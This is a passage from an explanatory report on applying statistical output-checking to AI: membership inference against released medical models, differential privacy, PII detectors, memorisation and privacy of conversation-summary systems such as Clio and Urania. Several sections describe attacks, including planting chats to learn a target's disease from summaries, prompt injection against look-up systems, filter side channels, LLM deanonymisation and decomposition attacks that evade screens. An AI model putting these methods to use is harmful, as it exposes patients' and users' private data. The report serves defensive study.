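Ten of the attack's 11 flags are right, so it exposes ten patients, although it reveals almost nothing about the other 990. Its overall accuracy hides this, because it is close to the 50% that tossing a coin would give. A checker wouldn't release a table with one revealing cell just because the average cell was harmless. Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022), in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*, similarly criticise privacy research for tending to report averages.

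Even a true positive rate can understate the risk to the most exposed records. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Aerni and colleagues in which an attack identified 4% of a whole dataset at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but identified the most exposed record 99.9% of the time.

The table also makes the attack look more accurate than it would be on a whole population, because half of the records in it are training data. If someone tried the attack on a city of a million people, 1,000 of them in the training data, it would flag the same ten patients and about 999 other people. Only 1% of the flags would be right because so few people are in the training data, just as most alarms about harmful answers are false when such answers are rare. The attack is much more dangerous to a patient who the attacker already suspects was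 in the study.

It isn't clear how often anyone would try to attack a released model. The GRAIMATTER team searched the literature in 2022 and found no case of a data breach from a trained model, though few such models had left secure environments by then. Brännvall and colleagues also mention a review by Jebreel and colleagues, who set five conditions for a membership inference attack to be a real threat and found no attack that met them all. This suggests that the danger to most patients is small for now, but nobody can take back a published model, and attacks are likely to improve.

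### Checks before and after training

SACRO-ML, the free package that Smith and colleagues describe, builds these tests into a researcher's ordinary work. Some of the people who developed ACRO, the tool for checking tables, also developed SACRO-ML.

The first checks run before training, so that researchers don't waste time training a model that can't pass. Standard software for decision trees allows a leaf with a single patient, which is like allowing a table cell that counts only one person. The secure research environment can set a higher minimum in a file that researchers can't change, and SACRO-ML warns them if their settings fall below it. SACRO-ML also warns about other settings likely to make a model fit its training data too closely, and uses differentially private versions of the training software where they exist.

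When the researcher asks for release, SACRO-ML checks whether she has changed the settings without retraining the model. It then attacks the model and writes a report for the output checker. One attack is LiRA. Another assumes the worst case, in which the attacker can practise on the model's predictions for both the training records and the held-back ones. No outsider would have that much information, but Smith and colleagues want a margin for attacks not yet invented.

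To test whether an attacker could fill in a patient's missing details, the package compares the attack's success rate on patients in the training data with its rate on patients outside it. If an attack correctly infers the weight category of 12% of the first group but only 4% of the second, the ratio is 3, and any ratio above 1 counts as a leak. If the rate were 12% for both groups, the model would be revealing only a general pattern.

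Smith and colleagues don't report how many leaky models the package catches. The best evidence on the early checks comes from Preen and Smith's study of tree-based models. They attacked models with many combinations of settings, repeating each attack ten times with 100 reference models each time. The settings that were riskiest on one dataset tended to be riskiest on the others, so simple rules could identify them before any training. Riskier models weren't more accurate, so researchers can often avoid the worst settings without losing accuracy.

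They also tried measurements of the finished model that take little compute, such as how many records share a leaf. LiRA usually succeeded against the models these measurements flagged, but it also succeeded against some they missed. A checker can therefore use the measurements to justify refusing a model, but not to show that one is safe. The GRAIMATTER experiments support this, since many settings that looked safe on one dataset were very unsafe on another. A checker who knows which of two settings is riskier still doesn't know whether either is acceptable for these patients.

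If the attack exposes ten patients, removing their records and retraining the model may expose others. Brännvall and colleagues describe an experiment in which Carlini and colleagues removed the most exposed tenth of the records and trained new models on the rest. Records that had been safe became exposed, probably because they were now the unusual ones.

### Advice for secure research environments

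The GRAIMATTER recommendations start long before a checker sees a model. Researchers and staff should agree at the outset on what kind of model to train and how to protect it, and ethics committees should consider the risks before they approve the project. Everyone involved needs training. The environment should set some data aside at the start and never give them to the researchers, because later comparisons are worthless if the held-back people differ from the others in some obvious way. Das and colleagues, whom Brännvall and colleagues cite, examined eight published collections of test data for large models and could tell training data from other data without looking at the model, better than the attacks under study could.

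When the researcher asks to release the model, staff should run the attacks and look beyond average scores. They should also read the training code, accept only certain file types, and check that the file is much smaller than the training data. These last checks partly guard against theft, since a dishonest researcher could hide records among the weights, though a single diagnosis would still be easy to hide.

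After release, a public register should show that the model exists and what controls apply to it. The recommendations don't cover differencing, where someone might learn from two outputs together what neither reveals alone. The GRAIMATTER team does give an example of it, in which researchers train one model to predict heart attacks and another to predict lung cancer on the same patients. A hospital that retrained its model every month would be releasing a long series of outputs that could be compared in this way.

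All this is a lot of work for a small, low-risk model. In July 2026 some of the same researchers proposed a more flexible framework, RELEASE-AI. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a project into design, governance, development, evaluation, disclosure control and release. For each of 28 actions, it specifies who is responsible, such as the researcher or the environment's operator, and whether that person must, should or could do it.

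The framework also sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak could do. A model of hospital bed use that only one hospital can run would presumably get light checks, and a published model trained on notes from an HIV clinic would get the strictest ones. This seems sensible, because being in a dataset of all hospital patients reveals very little, while being in the clinic's data reveals a diagnosis. The likelihood of an attack is harder to judge than the harm, especially for a published model, which anyone can attack for as long as copies exist.

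### Should the model leave at all?

UK LLC, which provides data from long-running British population studies, has the simplest policy. Researchers may use AI methods inside its environment, but they may not take any AI model out or bring a trained one in. UK LLC last revised this policy in May 2026 and expects to relax the limits on what researchers may bring in as people understand the risks better.

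A ban on releasing trained models requires no tests, and new attacks can't defeat it. But it also prevents a model that predicts hospital readmissions from being used to help patients, and other scientists can't rerun the model to check the published results. A ban may still be the responsible choice for a service without staff who can test models by attacking them.

Findata, Finland's authority for reusing health data, reviews models before allowing their release. Brännvall and colleagues report that its form has 28 questions on topics including the model, its training data and its intended use. Only one is about whether anyone has tested the model's resistance to attack.

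A service could instead keep the model on its own computers and let outsiders send in cases and receive predictions. The service can control who uses the model and how often, and withdraw it if someone discovers a better attack. It might even be able to host a model that contains patients' records. But keeping the weights secret doesn't stop LiRA, which works with predictions alone. The service could give only the answer "likely to return" or "unlikely to return", without the probability, which makes attacks harder but not impossible.

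Limits on the number of questions depend on knowing who is asking. Brännvall and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that campaigns to copy its models used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. A hospital service with a few hundred verified doctors would have much less trouble enforcing limits than a public website, though it would need funding to run. The GRAIMATTER team recommends that an outside party test the limits.

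Another option is to release the model under a licence that forbids attacks and limits its use to an agreed purpose. The GRAIMATTER team wants such terms on every released model, including free ones. The terms give a hospital that buys the model a good reason to comply, but they do little to deter an anonymous person who downloads it. UK Biobank's contracts didn't keep its data off a marketplace. A licence seems worth adding to tests and technical limits but too weak to replace them.

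### Training with noise

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect an output. It could in principle make release much safer because, unlike any test, its guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Training normally works in steps. At each step, the software takes a batch of examples and calculates how each one would change the weights, then applies the average change. The private version first shrinks any example's change that is larger than a limit *C*, so that no example can have much influence, and then adds random noise:

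change applied = (sum of the shrunken changes + noise) / B

Here *B* is the number of examples in the batch, and the noise for each weight has a standard deviation of σ × C. A large batch helps because it spreads the noise over more examples, but it takes more computing power. The noise can also make training unstable, according to Google Research's *VaultGemma*, a post about a language model trained this way.

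VaultGemma has a billion weights and was the largest open language model trained privately from the start when Google released it in 2025. Each training batch held about 518,000 passages. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's percentage scores with those of a recent Google model of the same size and GPT-2, a somewhat larger model from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
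|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| ARC-E (easier school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |

The VaultGemma team estimates that private training produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. In return, VaultGemma appears not to repeat its training data. The team gave it the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of about a million training passages, and it never produced the next 50, even approximately, though every earlier Gemma model sometimes did.

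The formal guarantee is weaker than that result suggests. VaultGemma's privacy loss ε is at most 2, so someone who was 50% sure that a passage was in the training data could become at most about 88% sure. But this limit covers only one passage of 1,024 tokens. If a person's address appeared in 50 passages, the limit on ε for all of them together would be 100, which guarantees almost no privacy.

A hospital would be more likely to take an existing model and train it further on its own records (fine-tuning). *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), a study from November, measured how much noise lowers accuracy at this stage. After ordinary fine-tuning, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B got 79.5% right on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. With noise added, it got 48.3% at an ε of 8 and 46.2% at an ε of 3. Guessing would get about a third right. Accuracy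 at sorting news stories by topic fell less, from 90.1% to 77.1% at an ε of 8.

Privately trained models also seem to make more things up. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including some about AI products that didn't exist when its original training data ended. They then asked it to write articles about those products and checked its claims against the Wikipedia articles. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of supported claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning with an ε of 16 gave 33.8%, though the difference from ordinary fine-tuning could be due to chance. With an ε of 8, the share was 31.6%, no better than before fine-tuning.

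A private model is supposed to miss a fact that appears in only one record. But instead of leaving the fact out, these models wrote something false, which would be dangerous in a summary of a patient's notes. Facts that appeared several times in the training data were more likely to be retained, except under the strictest privacy budgets.

Even with these losses, the guarantee was very loose. With an ε of 8, someone who was 50% sure could in theory become 99.97% sure. That is the worst case, and a real attack might achieve far less, so a checker still has to run one to find out. For the smaller models that secure research environments mostly deal with, safer settings may often be better than noise, at least until someone finds a way to add noise with smaller losses.

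### When is a model anonymous in law?

A service that knows how much a model leaks still has to decide whether that is too much. In Europe this is partly a legal question, because data protection law doesn't apply to anonymous data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explained in a December 2024 opinion when an AI model counts as anonymous. A model trained on personal data qualifies only if there is an insignificant chance of extracting anyone's data from it, either directly or by asking it questions. In July 2026 the board published draft guidelines on anonymisation that also cover models.

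As Brännvall and colleagues explain, an inference about a person counts under the draft only if it depends on that person's own data. If a model trained without John Smith's record supports the same conclusion about him, the conclusion comes from the population at large. Differential privacy limits the difference that one person's record makes to a model, and membership inference tries to detect that difference. The draft also allows a model to be anonymous for one recipient and not for another, so the result of the check may depend on whether the model goes to one hospital or onto the internet.

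The draft calls for testing but doesn't explain how to show that a test works. Brännvall and colleagues illustrate this gap with a test that wrongly flags one record in 1,000. If a checker tries it on 1,000 training records and the model leaks nothing, one flag is likely by chance. Three or more flags would occur by chance about 8% of the time, and four or more about 2%, so the checker needs at least four to be reasonably confident of a leak.

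If the attack catches every leak, about 0.67% of the records, or those of roughly seven people, must leak to have a 95% chance of getting four. If it catches one in ten, 6.8% must leak, or the records of 68 people. "No leak found" could therefore mean that dozens of patients are exposed, while the law requires the risk to be insignificant for each of them.

The result also depends on how much computing power the tester uses. In one of Brännvall's experiments, an attack with 64 reference models identified 12.9% of training records at a false positive rate of 1%. With eight reference models, it identified 9.2% or 2.7%, depending on a technical choice in the calculation. A service with little computing power could therefore report 2.7% without being dishonest.

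Other fields deal with this by checking the test itself. Under EU rules, a screening method for drug residues in food animals may pass at most 5% of the samples that exceed the limit, and laboratories can check this with samples whose contents they know. Brännvall and colleagues know of no similar arrangement for models. They find no agreed collection of models with known leaks, no routine comparison of different tools on the same cases, and nobody with the authority to approve a test. They also know of no data protection authority that has decided what value of ε is low enough.

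Their paper argues for such a system but doesn't try one out, though part of it could start now. A tester can plant invented patient records in the training data and see whether the attack finds them, just as a service can plant revealing tables among real requests. If the attack misses the invented patients, its failure to find real ones is weak evidence that the model doesn't reveal them. Even if it finds the invented patients, the tester still has to assume that real patients with unusual records are about as easy to find. The tester has to plant the records before training and run the attack before anyone deletes the original data, because nobody can repeat the comparison afterwards.

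## Can these methods keep private information out of AI answers?

Private information can leave an AI system in three ways. The model may repeat text it memorised during training, or pass on information from a file it can look up. The operator may also publish summaries, usually written by a model, of users' conversations. Output checking fits these summaries best, because software can count the conversations in the group each one describes.

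### What detectors miss

Operators often start with a detector, a program that marks names, phone numbers, card numbers and similar details so that other software can remove them. They can run it on training data, on a document before a model reads it, or on a finished answer.

Personal details with a fixed format are the easiest to find. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested an OpenAI detector on 32 collections of text in 14 languages. It scored 0.78 out of 1 for email addresses and 0.76 for phone numbers, but only 0.49 for postal addresses and 0.40 for people's names. In most subject areas, it found 70% to 85% of the personal details, and 31% to 54% of what it marked was personal.

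Uppala considers this a good balance where privacy is critical, since a missed detail does more harm than an unnecessary removal. But one document may contain many details. If each letter contains ten details and the detector has an independent 85% chance of finding each one, it finds all ten in only about one letter in five (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.2).

Detectors' scores also depend on who decided what counts as personal. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) compares several detectors, each set to raise false alarms on at most 0.25% of real chats. The paper's own detector found about 99% of the card numbers in one collection, while one from NVIDIA found 71%. For driving licence numbers, the paper's detector found 95% when judged by the paper's labels and 60% when judged by the collection's original ones. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) describes a collection of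 legal and medical questions that labels only details about the person asking, so a detector that also flags other people's names gets a lower score.

Even a perfect detector would only remove direct identifiers, as a secure research environment does before a researcher arrives. People often remain recognisable from the rest. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about treatment for multiple sclerosis and mentions that she is a vet with twins. Software removes her name and phone number but leaves the city, which has 400,000 adults. If one adult in 2,000 is a vet, half of the vets are women, one in 50 has twins and these facts are unrelated, the number of people who fit is

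400,000 × 1/2,000 × 1/2 × 1/50 = 2

A local news story about a vet's twins could show which of the two vets who fit the description she is. Removing the city would help, unless she also mentions a local hospital or football club. A few ordinary characteristics were also enough to single out most patients in Schlörer's medical database.

Language models can now do this detective work. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) re-identified participants in interviews Anthropic had published with professionals about working with AI. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) applies language models to the same task on a large scale, and *AgentDoxx* (2026) uses AI agents that search the web. These methods need some trace of the person online, so they won't work on everyone. But they probably make the search much less work, so someone might use software to try to identify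 a thousand strangers they would never have traced by hand.

Statisticians would protect the vet by making the facts about her less specific, describing her as a professional with children. But this may also remove what made the text worth reading.

### Text the model has memorised

Researchers disagree about how much memorised text matters. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue in *Position* that the danger is overrated. In their view, text that appears fewer than four times in the training data poses no significant risk, and developers now train on collections so large and varied that most passages leave little trace.

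Models can reveal text that appears more often in their training data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment with GPT-J, an old model whose training data included emails from the energy company Enron. The researchers prompted it 5,000 times with only a blank email header, and its replies contained 374 different addresses from the Enron emails. They had to check each address against the training data, because a model that starts to write an email address will almost always finish with something that looks like one.

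Further training can make it easier to extract private information that a model has already memorised. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) describes training three models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, on factual questions that contained no personal data. Afterwards, it was easier to extract Enron addresses the models had memorised earlier. The models never produced decoy addresses they hadn't seen, so they weren't just guessing better. The tests developers usually run before a release would not have revealed the change. The experiment covers only one kind of detail from one well-known collection, but it is a good reason to repeat leak tests after every round of training.

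A statistic usually becomes safer to publish as more people contribute to it, but a home address becomes easier to extract from a model as more copies of it enter the training data. An operator applying the threshold rule would need to count the people a passage describes rather than the copies of it, because extra copies of one person's address don't increase that count.

An operator can instead compare each answer with the training data and block exact matches. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) showed that this doesn't stop leaks, even when the filter blocks short snippets. A model might, for example, write a phone number in words.

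Such a filter can also reveal information by blocking a reply. Suppose someone has a sentence from a clinic's letter about John Smith and wants to know whether the letter was in the training data. They paste in the sentence and ask the model to repeat it. Any model can do this, whether or not it was trained on the sentence. If the filter blocks the reply, the sentence was in the training data.

Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* that filters of this kind allow almost perfect membership inference. They used the method to work out the cutoff date of the training data for GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. With a different model, they recovered private keys, the secret codes that give access to a computer. This can work even for keys the model hasn't memorised, so the filter can leak information that the model alone would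 not.

This is the problem of the auditor whose refusal revealed that *c* was 9. The remedy was to base every refusal on what the questioner already knew. A filter that looks up the training data can't do this, but one that blocks anything formatted like a phone number can. It refuses memorised and invented numbers alike, so its refusals reveal nothing about the training data. However, it also blocks numbers that are meant to be public, such as the public library's.

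Other protections can backfire in similar ways. Some systems compare questions from different users to catch an attacker who has opened many accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues found that one user could then learn what others had asked by seeing which questions the system rejected. They also found that removing duplicates from the training data, which normally reduces memorisation, can invalidate the guarantee of differential privacy. The guarantee doesn't account for one person's text being kept or removed depending on whether it resembles someone else's.

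### Records the system can look up

Suppose a hospital connects an assistant to its patient records. Removing every name from the answers would make the assistant useless, because a nurse who asks about Mr Smith's allergies needs to know that the answer is about him. Instead, the screen has to check whether the user is allowed to see the record.

The hospital can prevent most disclosures of private information before the model writes anything. If the software retrieves only records the nurse is already allowed to see, the model can't reveal any others, however she words her question. This follows the logic of the Five Safes and is more reliable than checking the finished answer, because a model can paraphrase a diagnosis in ways a detector would miss.

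Limiting access is even more important because outsiders may be able to influence the model. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document or email that the model will later read. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, cite attacks of this type that revealed whether a document was in a system's files or reconstructed its contents. They also note that an attacker can ask a look-up system any question, while someone reading a published summary is limited to what it contains.

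When a question put to such an assistant is statistical, the older methods apply almost unchanged. A manager could subtract one count from another, for example, to learn whether a ward's newest recruit took sick leave for stress. The database can count the people behind each answer, so it can enforce a threshold, add noise or keep a privacy budget, but it has to do this before the figure reaches the model. If the model reads the individual records and counts them itself, no threshold applies, and the manager may be able to get it to answer with the right prompt.

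### Who is telling whom, and why?

A user's right to open a record doesn't determine where its contents may go next. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, called contextual integrity, addresses this question. She argues that people want information to move in ways that fit the setting in which they shared it, not just to keep it secret. To judge a disclosure, one has to know whom the information concerns, what kind of information it is, who sends it, who receives it and on what terms.

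A clinic may tell a surgeon in confidence that a patient has HIV, because the surgeon needs to know to treat her. It would be wrong for the surgeon to tell the patient's employer, even in the same words. A detector that checks only the wording can't tell these two disclosures apart. The theory also explains why revealing a detail can be harmful even if it is already public. For example, it may be fine to give someone's home address to a courier but harmful to give it to a violent former partner.

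AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, can reveal private information without anyone attacking them. Suppose a woman asks an agent to move a meeting. The agent reads her calendar and writes to her colleague that she has chemotherapy on Tuesday. She had allowed it to read the calendar and send the email, but the colleague only needed to know that she was busy. A useful screen would check whether each message is appropriate for its recipient and purpose. A simpler protection is to show the agent only the times she is free, so that it never sees the chemotherapy appointment.

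When statisticians check an output for publication, they mostly avoid these questions by assuming that anyone may read it, including the person's employer and former partner. This assumption is stricter than contextual integrity, which would let the surgeon have the diagnosis, but it is much easier to apply.

The operator of a workplace assistant might manage the harder test, because it knows who has logged in and what their job is. It could give these facts to a model along with a written policy. A public chatbot's operator usually has to rely on users to say who they are. Contextual integrity provides questions for a checker to ask but no threshold, and people disagree about what a setting allows even when they have full information. For example, an employee who reports a manager's fraud to a regulator breaks the firm's expectations of confidence, but many people would say the employee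 is right.

### Summaries of many conversations

AI companies and outside researchers want to know what people use AI systems for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find out without having staff read the conversations. Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights.

Anthropic's model Claude first summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details. Software then sorts similar summaries into groups and discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. Claude writes a title and a short description for each remaining group, again without private details. Finally, a model reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains such details. The team estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

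This closely resembles output checking. The records stay inside, only descriptions of groups come out, and each group has to meet a threshold. Counting accounts as well as conversations matters because one person could have had all 50 conversations in a group. The ABS counts businesses as well as employees for the same reason. The system's designers also treat information as private if it identifies a village of 100 people or a firm of 15, which covers part of what statisticians call class disclosure.

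Anthropic turns off the minimum group sizes and the final check when its safety staff use Clio to look for abuse, because they need to trace individual accounts. It restricts those results to a small number of authorised staff.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the protections by having an automated auditor grade material from 5,000 conversations. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the first summaries and none of the group descriptions. In a separate check, the auditor graded 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly. These results are encouraging, but nobody in the test was trying to cause a leak, and there were far fewer than 5,000 group descriptions to check because each one covers many conversations. A description can also pass if it narrows someone down to a few thousand people, and a few more facts can quickly reduce that number, as in the example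 of the vet with twins.

### Planting secrets to see whether they leak

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested summaries of grouped conversations by planting recognisable strings, such as fake email addresses, in 3,000 invented conversations. When the software described each group by quoting typical conversations, planted strings leaked from 50 of the 52 groups that contained them. After Mehta withheld groups of fewer than 25 conversations and removed anything that looked like an identifier, no planted strings leaked, but the number of published groups fell from 54 to 32.

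The removal software had a pattern for the planted strings, so the clean result is weaker evidence than it seems. Mehta also counted only exact copies, so a description that identified someone in other words would not have been counted. The clearest lesson is that a summary shouldn't quote its sources, because a group of 25 doesn't protect a person whose email address is in the description.

Annamalai and colleagues tested an attack on their own copy of Clio. They ran it on 1,000 real chats from WildChat, a public collection, and added invented medical chats as targets. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, could add chats to the data, and tried to learn the target's disease. With Claude models running the system, the attacker named the right disease for 39% of the targets, compared with 22% for a guess based on the known facts alone. When the attacker answered only if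 a description clearly matched the target and named a disease, it answered for 17% of the targets, and all of those answers were correct.

Every threshold assumes that contributors don't pool what they know, and the attack exploits that assumption. A minimum of 50 chats protects a user only if the other 49 come from different people. If an attacker wrote those 49, the group effectively contains only that user's chat.

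The attack extracted a disease from 163 group descriptions across four families of models, and the automated auditor rejected none of them. It gave more than half of them the best possible grade, on the grounds that they contained no names and that the ages and symptoms were common. This is the mistake of treating direct identifiers as the only privacy risk.

The attack worked less well on larger collections. With 100,000 chats and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it exposed 2% of the targets when Claude models ran the system. Those answers were again all correct, and a statistics office wouldn't accept a method certain to expose two people in every hundred. However, the experiment left out human review, and all the targets were invented. It is better evidence that the design has a weakness than of how often anyone could exploit it on the live system.

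### What Anthropic's outside audit tested

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research teams design studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The teams received only descriptions and counts of groups of conversations, which resembles remote execution. Anthropic's staff read every description before release. *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that staff edited or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, in some cases because a description explained how users had got round the company's safeguards.

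Anthropic also gave the results to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify someone. They identified no one, but they did link one group to a popular open-source program, because the group's description had kept some of the program's distinctive wording. Anthropic didn't count this as a breach, since many unrelated people use the program, but it plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

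Annamalai and colleagues object that this audit doesn't rule out their attack, and they seem to be right, because the specialists worked from published results and didn't plant conversations. Anthropic considers planting possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile, because it reveals a study's dates only afterwards and the planted conversations would have to survive random sampling and then human review. Its critics reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn about a study in advance, and that malicious users already send Claude huge numbers of conversations. Human review also can't be relied on to catch every leak. In a disguised version of the attack, only about 15% of the revealing descriptions from Claude models contained an age, a gender or a symptom that might have alerted a reader.

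The threat model that Anthropic published with the audit covers several risks familiar from statistical tables. For example, if 70 of a group's 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium, the remaining one must show high frustration, even if Anthropic has hidden that category. A statistics office would hide a second category so that readers couldn't work out the first by subtraction. Anthropic treats the recovered count as harmful only if it reveals something about an identifiable person. That standard is reasonable for frustration, but it would be riskier if the hidden category were suicidal thoughts and the group were users of one small college's chatbot.

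Differencing between studies is less of a concern because each study draws its own random sample from its own period. Anthropic says it would reconsider this if it ran several studies on the same sample.

These protections make research harder. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that the reviews slowed the project. A badly worded question can also put conversations in misleading categories, and the mistake is hard to notice when nobody can read the conversations. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read every conversation, but some questions that worked there failed on conversations with Claude, whose users ask for different things.

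OpenAI's system avoids some of the danger by producing tables instead of descriptions. Annamalai and colleagues explain that it removes personal details, sorts conversations into categories chosen in advance, and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. Because the categories are fixed, they can't repeat a user's secret. But rare combinations of categories might still single someone out, and an attacker could fill up a group here too.

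### Adding noise to the summaries

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Google that offers differential privacy. The system adds noise when it forms the groups, counts their members and counts how often keywords from a fixed list apply to them. A model then writes each group's description from the most common keywords, without seeing any conversation. Nothing the model writes can weaken the privacy guarantee, because it works only from material that is already protected.

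The noise removes a lot of detail. Without noise, the system covered 91% of the topics that an ordinary system found in the same conversations. With a total privacy loss ε of about 17, it covered 72%, and with an ε of about 5, only 8%. Lowering ε from about 17 to about 5 also reduced the number of groups from about 3,700 to 300. Unusual topics probably disappear first, much as small towns lose the most detail when a statistics office merges areas. *SHIP* (2026) proposes another differentially private system, designed to show how several characteristics of conversations occur together, which keywords don't show well.

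Noise weakened the planted-chat attack. When Annamalai and colleagues tried it on Urania with Claude models and an ε of 25, only 48% of the attacker's confident answers were right, because the noise sometimes put an unrelated disease into a description. An ε of 25 guarantees almost no privacy in theory, so this protection comes from how the noise happened to affect one attack, and a better one might get past it.

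Google has since used Urania with a far stricter limit. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) studied 2.1 million conversations in which people used Gemini to create or edit images. All the published statistics together have an ε of at most 0.04, so someone who was 50% sure that a particular conversation was in the data could become at most 51% sure after seeing them. The study still describes about 800 groups of conversations, from logo designs to photographs turned into oil paintings, and leaves out any group with fewer than 50.

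The size of the dataset helps, and so does random sampling. If each conversation has a probability *q* of entering the study, and the analysis of the sample has a privacy loss of ε, the loss for any conversation is at most

ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

With a *q* of 2% and an ε of 1, this comes to about 0.034. Anthropic also relies on sampling but adds no noise, so it has no such limit, and only the other safeguards protect a user whose conversation is sampled. However, the noise prevented Google's researchers from precisely comparing how wordy people's requests were.

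Google's guarantee covers only one conversation, as VaultGemma's covers only one passage. For someone with 100 conversations about the same illness, the limit on ε would be 4, and an attacker who was 50% sure could become 98% sure. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) explains that protecting a user would require a limit on how much each person contributes and a record of the privacy loss at every stage. The simplest limit would be one conversation per account, though a person with several accounts would still count more than once.

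## Can these methods keep hazardous knowledge out of AI answers?

Output checkers protect the people in a known set of records, but hazardous information doesn't come from such a set and usually isn't about particular people. Much of it is also published in pieces across textbooks, patents and journals. An AI operator that blocked every piece would block a large part of chemistry and biology, so it has to judge how much an answer adds to what the user could already do.

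Anthropic uses this test in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model past its safeguards. One example is a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw. The jailbreak would have been rated severe in December 2021 if no other tool could have found the flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak scores zero today.

Statisticians also define disclosure as learning something new, but the risk from a published table usually grows over time, because readers can combine it with every later release. A hazardous fact, by contrast, can become less worth withholding once it is easy to find elsewhere.

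The same answer can also be harmful or valuable depending on who gets it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A checker can see that a table cell covers two people without knowing who will read the table, but can't tell from an explanation of the venom whether the reader wants to treat patients or poison someone.

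### When harmless facts add up to a secret

The US government has a rule for a similar problem. An executive order quoted by the Federation of American Scientists let officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they revealed a connection that no single item revealed, and if that connection itself qualified as secret. A later order has replaced this one, but the rule still applies.

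The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) explains how to classify combinations of information. Senior officials decide which combinations are secret and list them in a guide, with the level of secrecy and how long it lasts. Staff who write documents look them up there. The officials have to show that the combination reveals something its parts don't. A large amount of information in one place isn't enough unless they can explain how its release would damage national security. If they seriously doubt that something needs to be secret, they must leave it unclassified.

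In practice, volume still prompts reviews. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the US Navy told its classifiers to consider the rule because the Navy stores and transmits a large amount of data.

Some specialists think the rule is a mistake. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter first published as an article in 1992, argues that if every piece is available, an adversary can assemble them too, so keeping the assembled document secret achieves nothing. It prefers what it calls the keystone principle, which says that if the whole picture is secret, at least one piece of it must be secret too. This principle closely resembles secondary suppression in a statistical table.

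The chapter also describes how hard it can be to apply the compilation rule. If the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are secret, nobody can say whether a list of 23 or 499 locations is secret.

In a 1982 case, a reporter asked for the US Army's resource ratings for all 168 of its major combat units. The Army refused to release the full list, although its own regulations said that a single unit's ratings were unclassified. A trial court ordered the release, partly because different people could have asked for the ratings one unit at a time. An appeals court sided with the Army, which had meanwhile made each unit's ratings confidential, in line with the keystone principle.

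The average earnings of 16 villagers and of 15 of them each revealed almost nothing, but together they revealed the remaining villager's salary. This is why one of the chapter's arguments, that any number of harmless items must add up to no harm, is weaker. The likely defence is that one of the averages should have been secret from the start.

AI operators can't easily follow the keystone principle, because they don't control the pieces of information. They can stop their models from supplying a fact, but the fact stays in the library, and students lose a useful answer. The compilation rule may fit AI answers better than it fits government documents. Even the chapter accepts that a compilation may deserve secrecy if its author added something substantial, for instance by using expert judgement to pick out the reliable facts. A capable model does this whenever it tells a user which of many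 published methods works.

The chapter tells reviewers to assume that the reader is an expert who already knows everything unclassified on the subject. This assumption is cautious when protecting a secret, because such a reader can make the most of a small clue. It isn't always cautious for an AI answer, because an explanation that teaches an expert nothing might help a beginner a great deal. An operator therefore has to consider several kinds of user.

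A government reviewer also sees the whole document before release, while a chatbot gives its answers one at a time. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that individually permissible answers can add up to a harmful whole, and that screens have limited ability to prevent this if they can't link one request to another.

### Screens for weapons knowledge

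Anthropic's constitutional classifiers screen AI output for knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their name comes from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow and block. Anthropic uses the rules to generate examples of harmful and harmless conversations and trains the classifiers on those.

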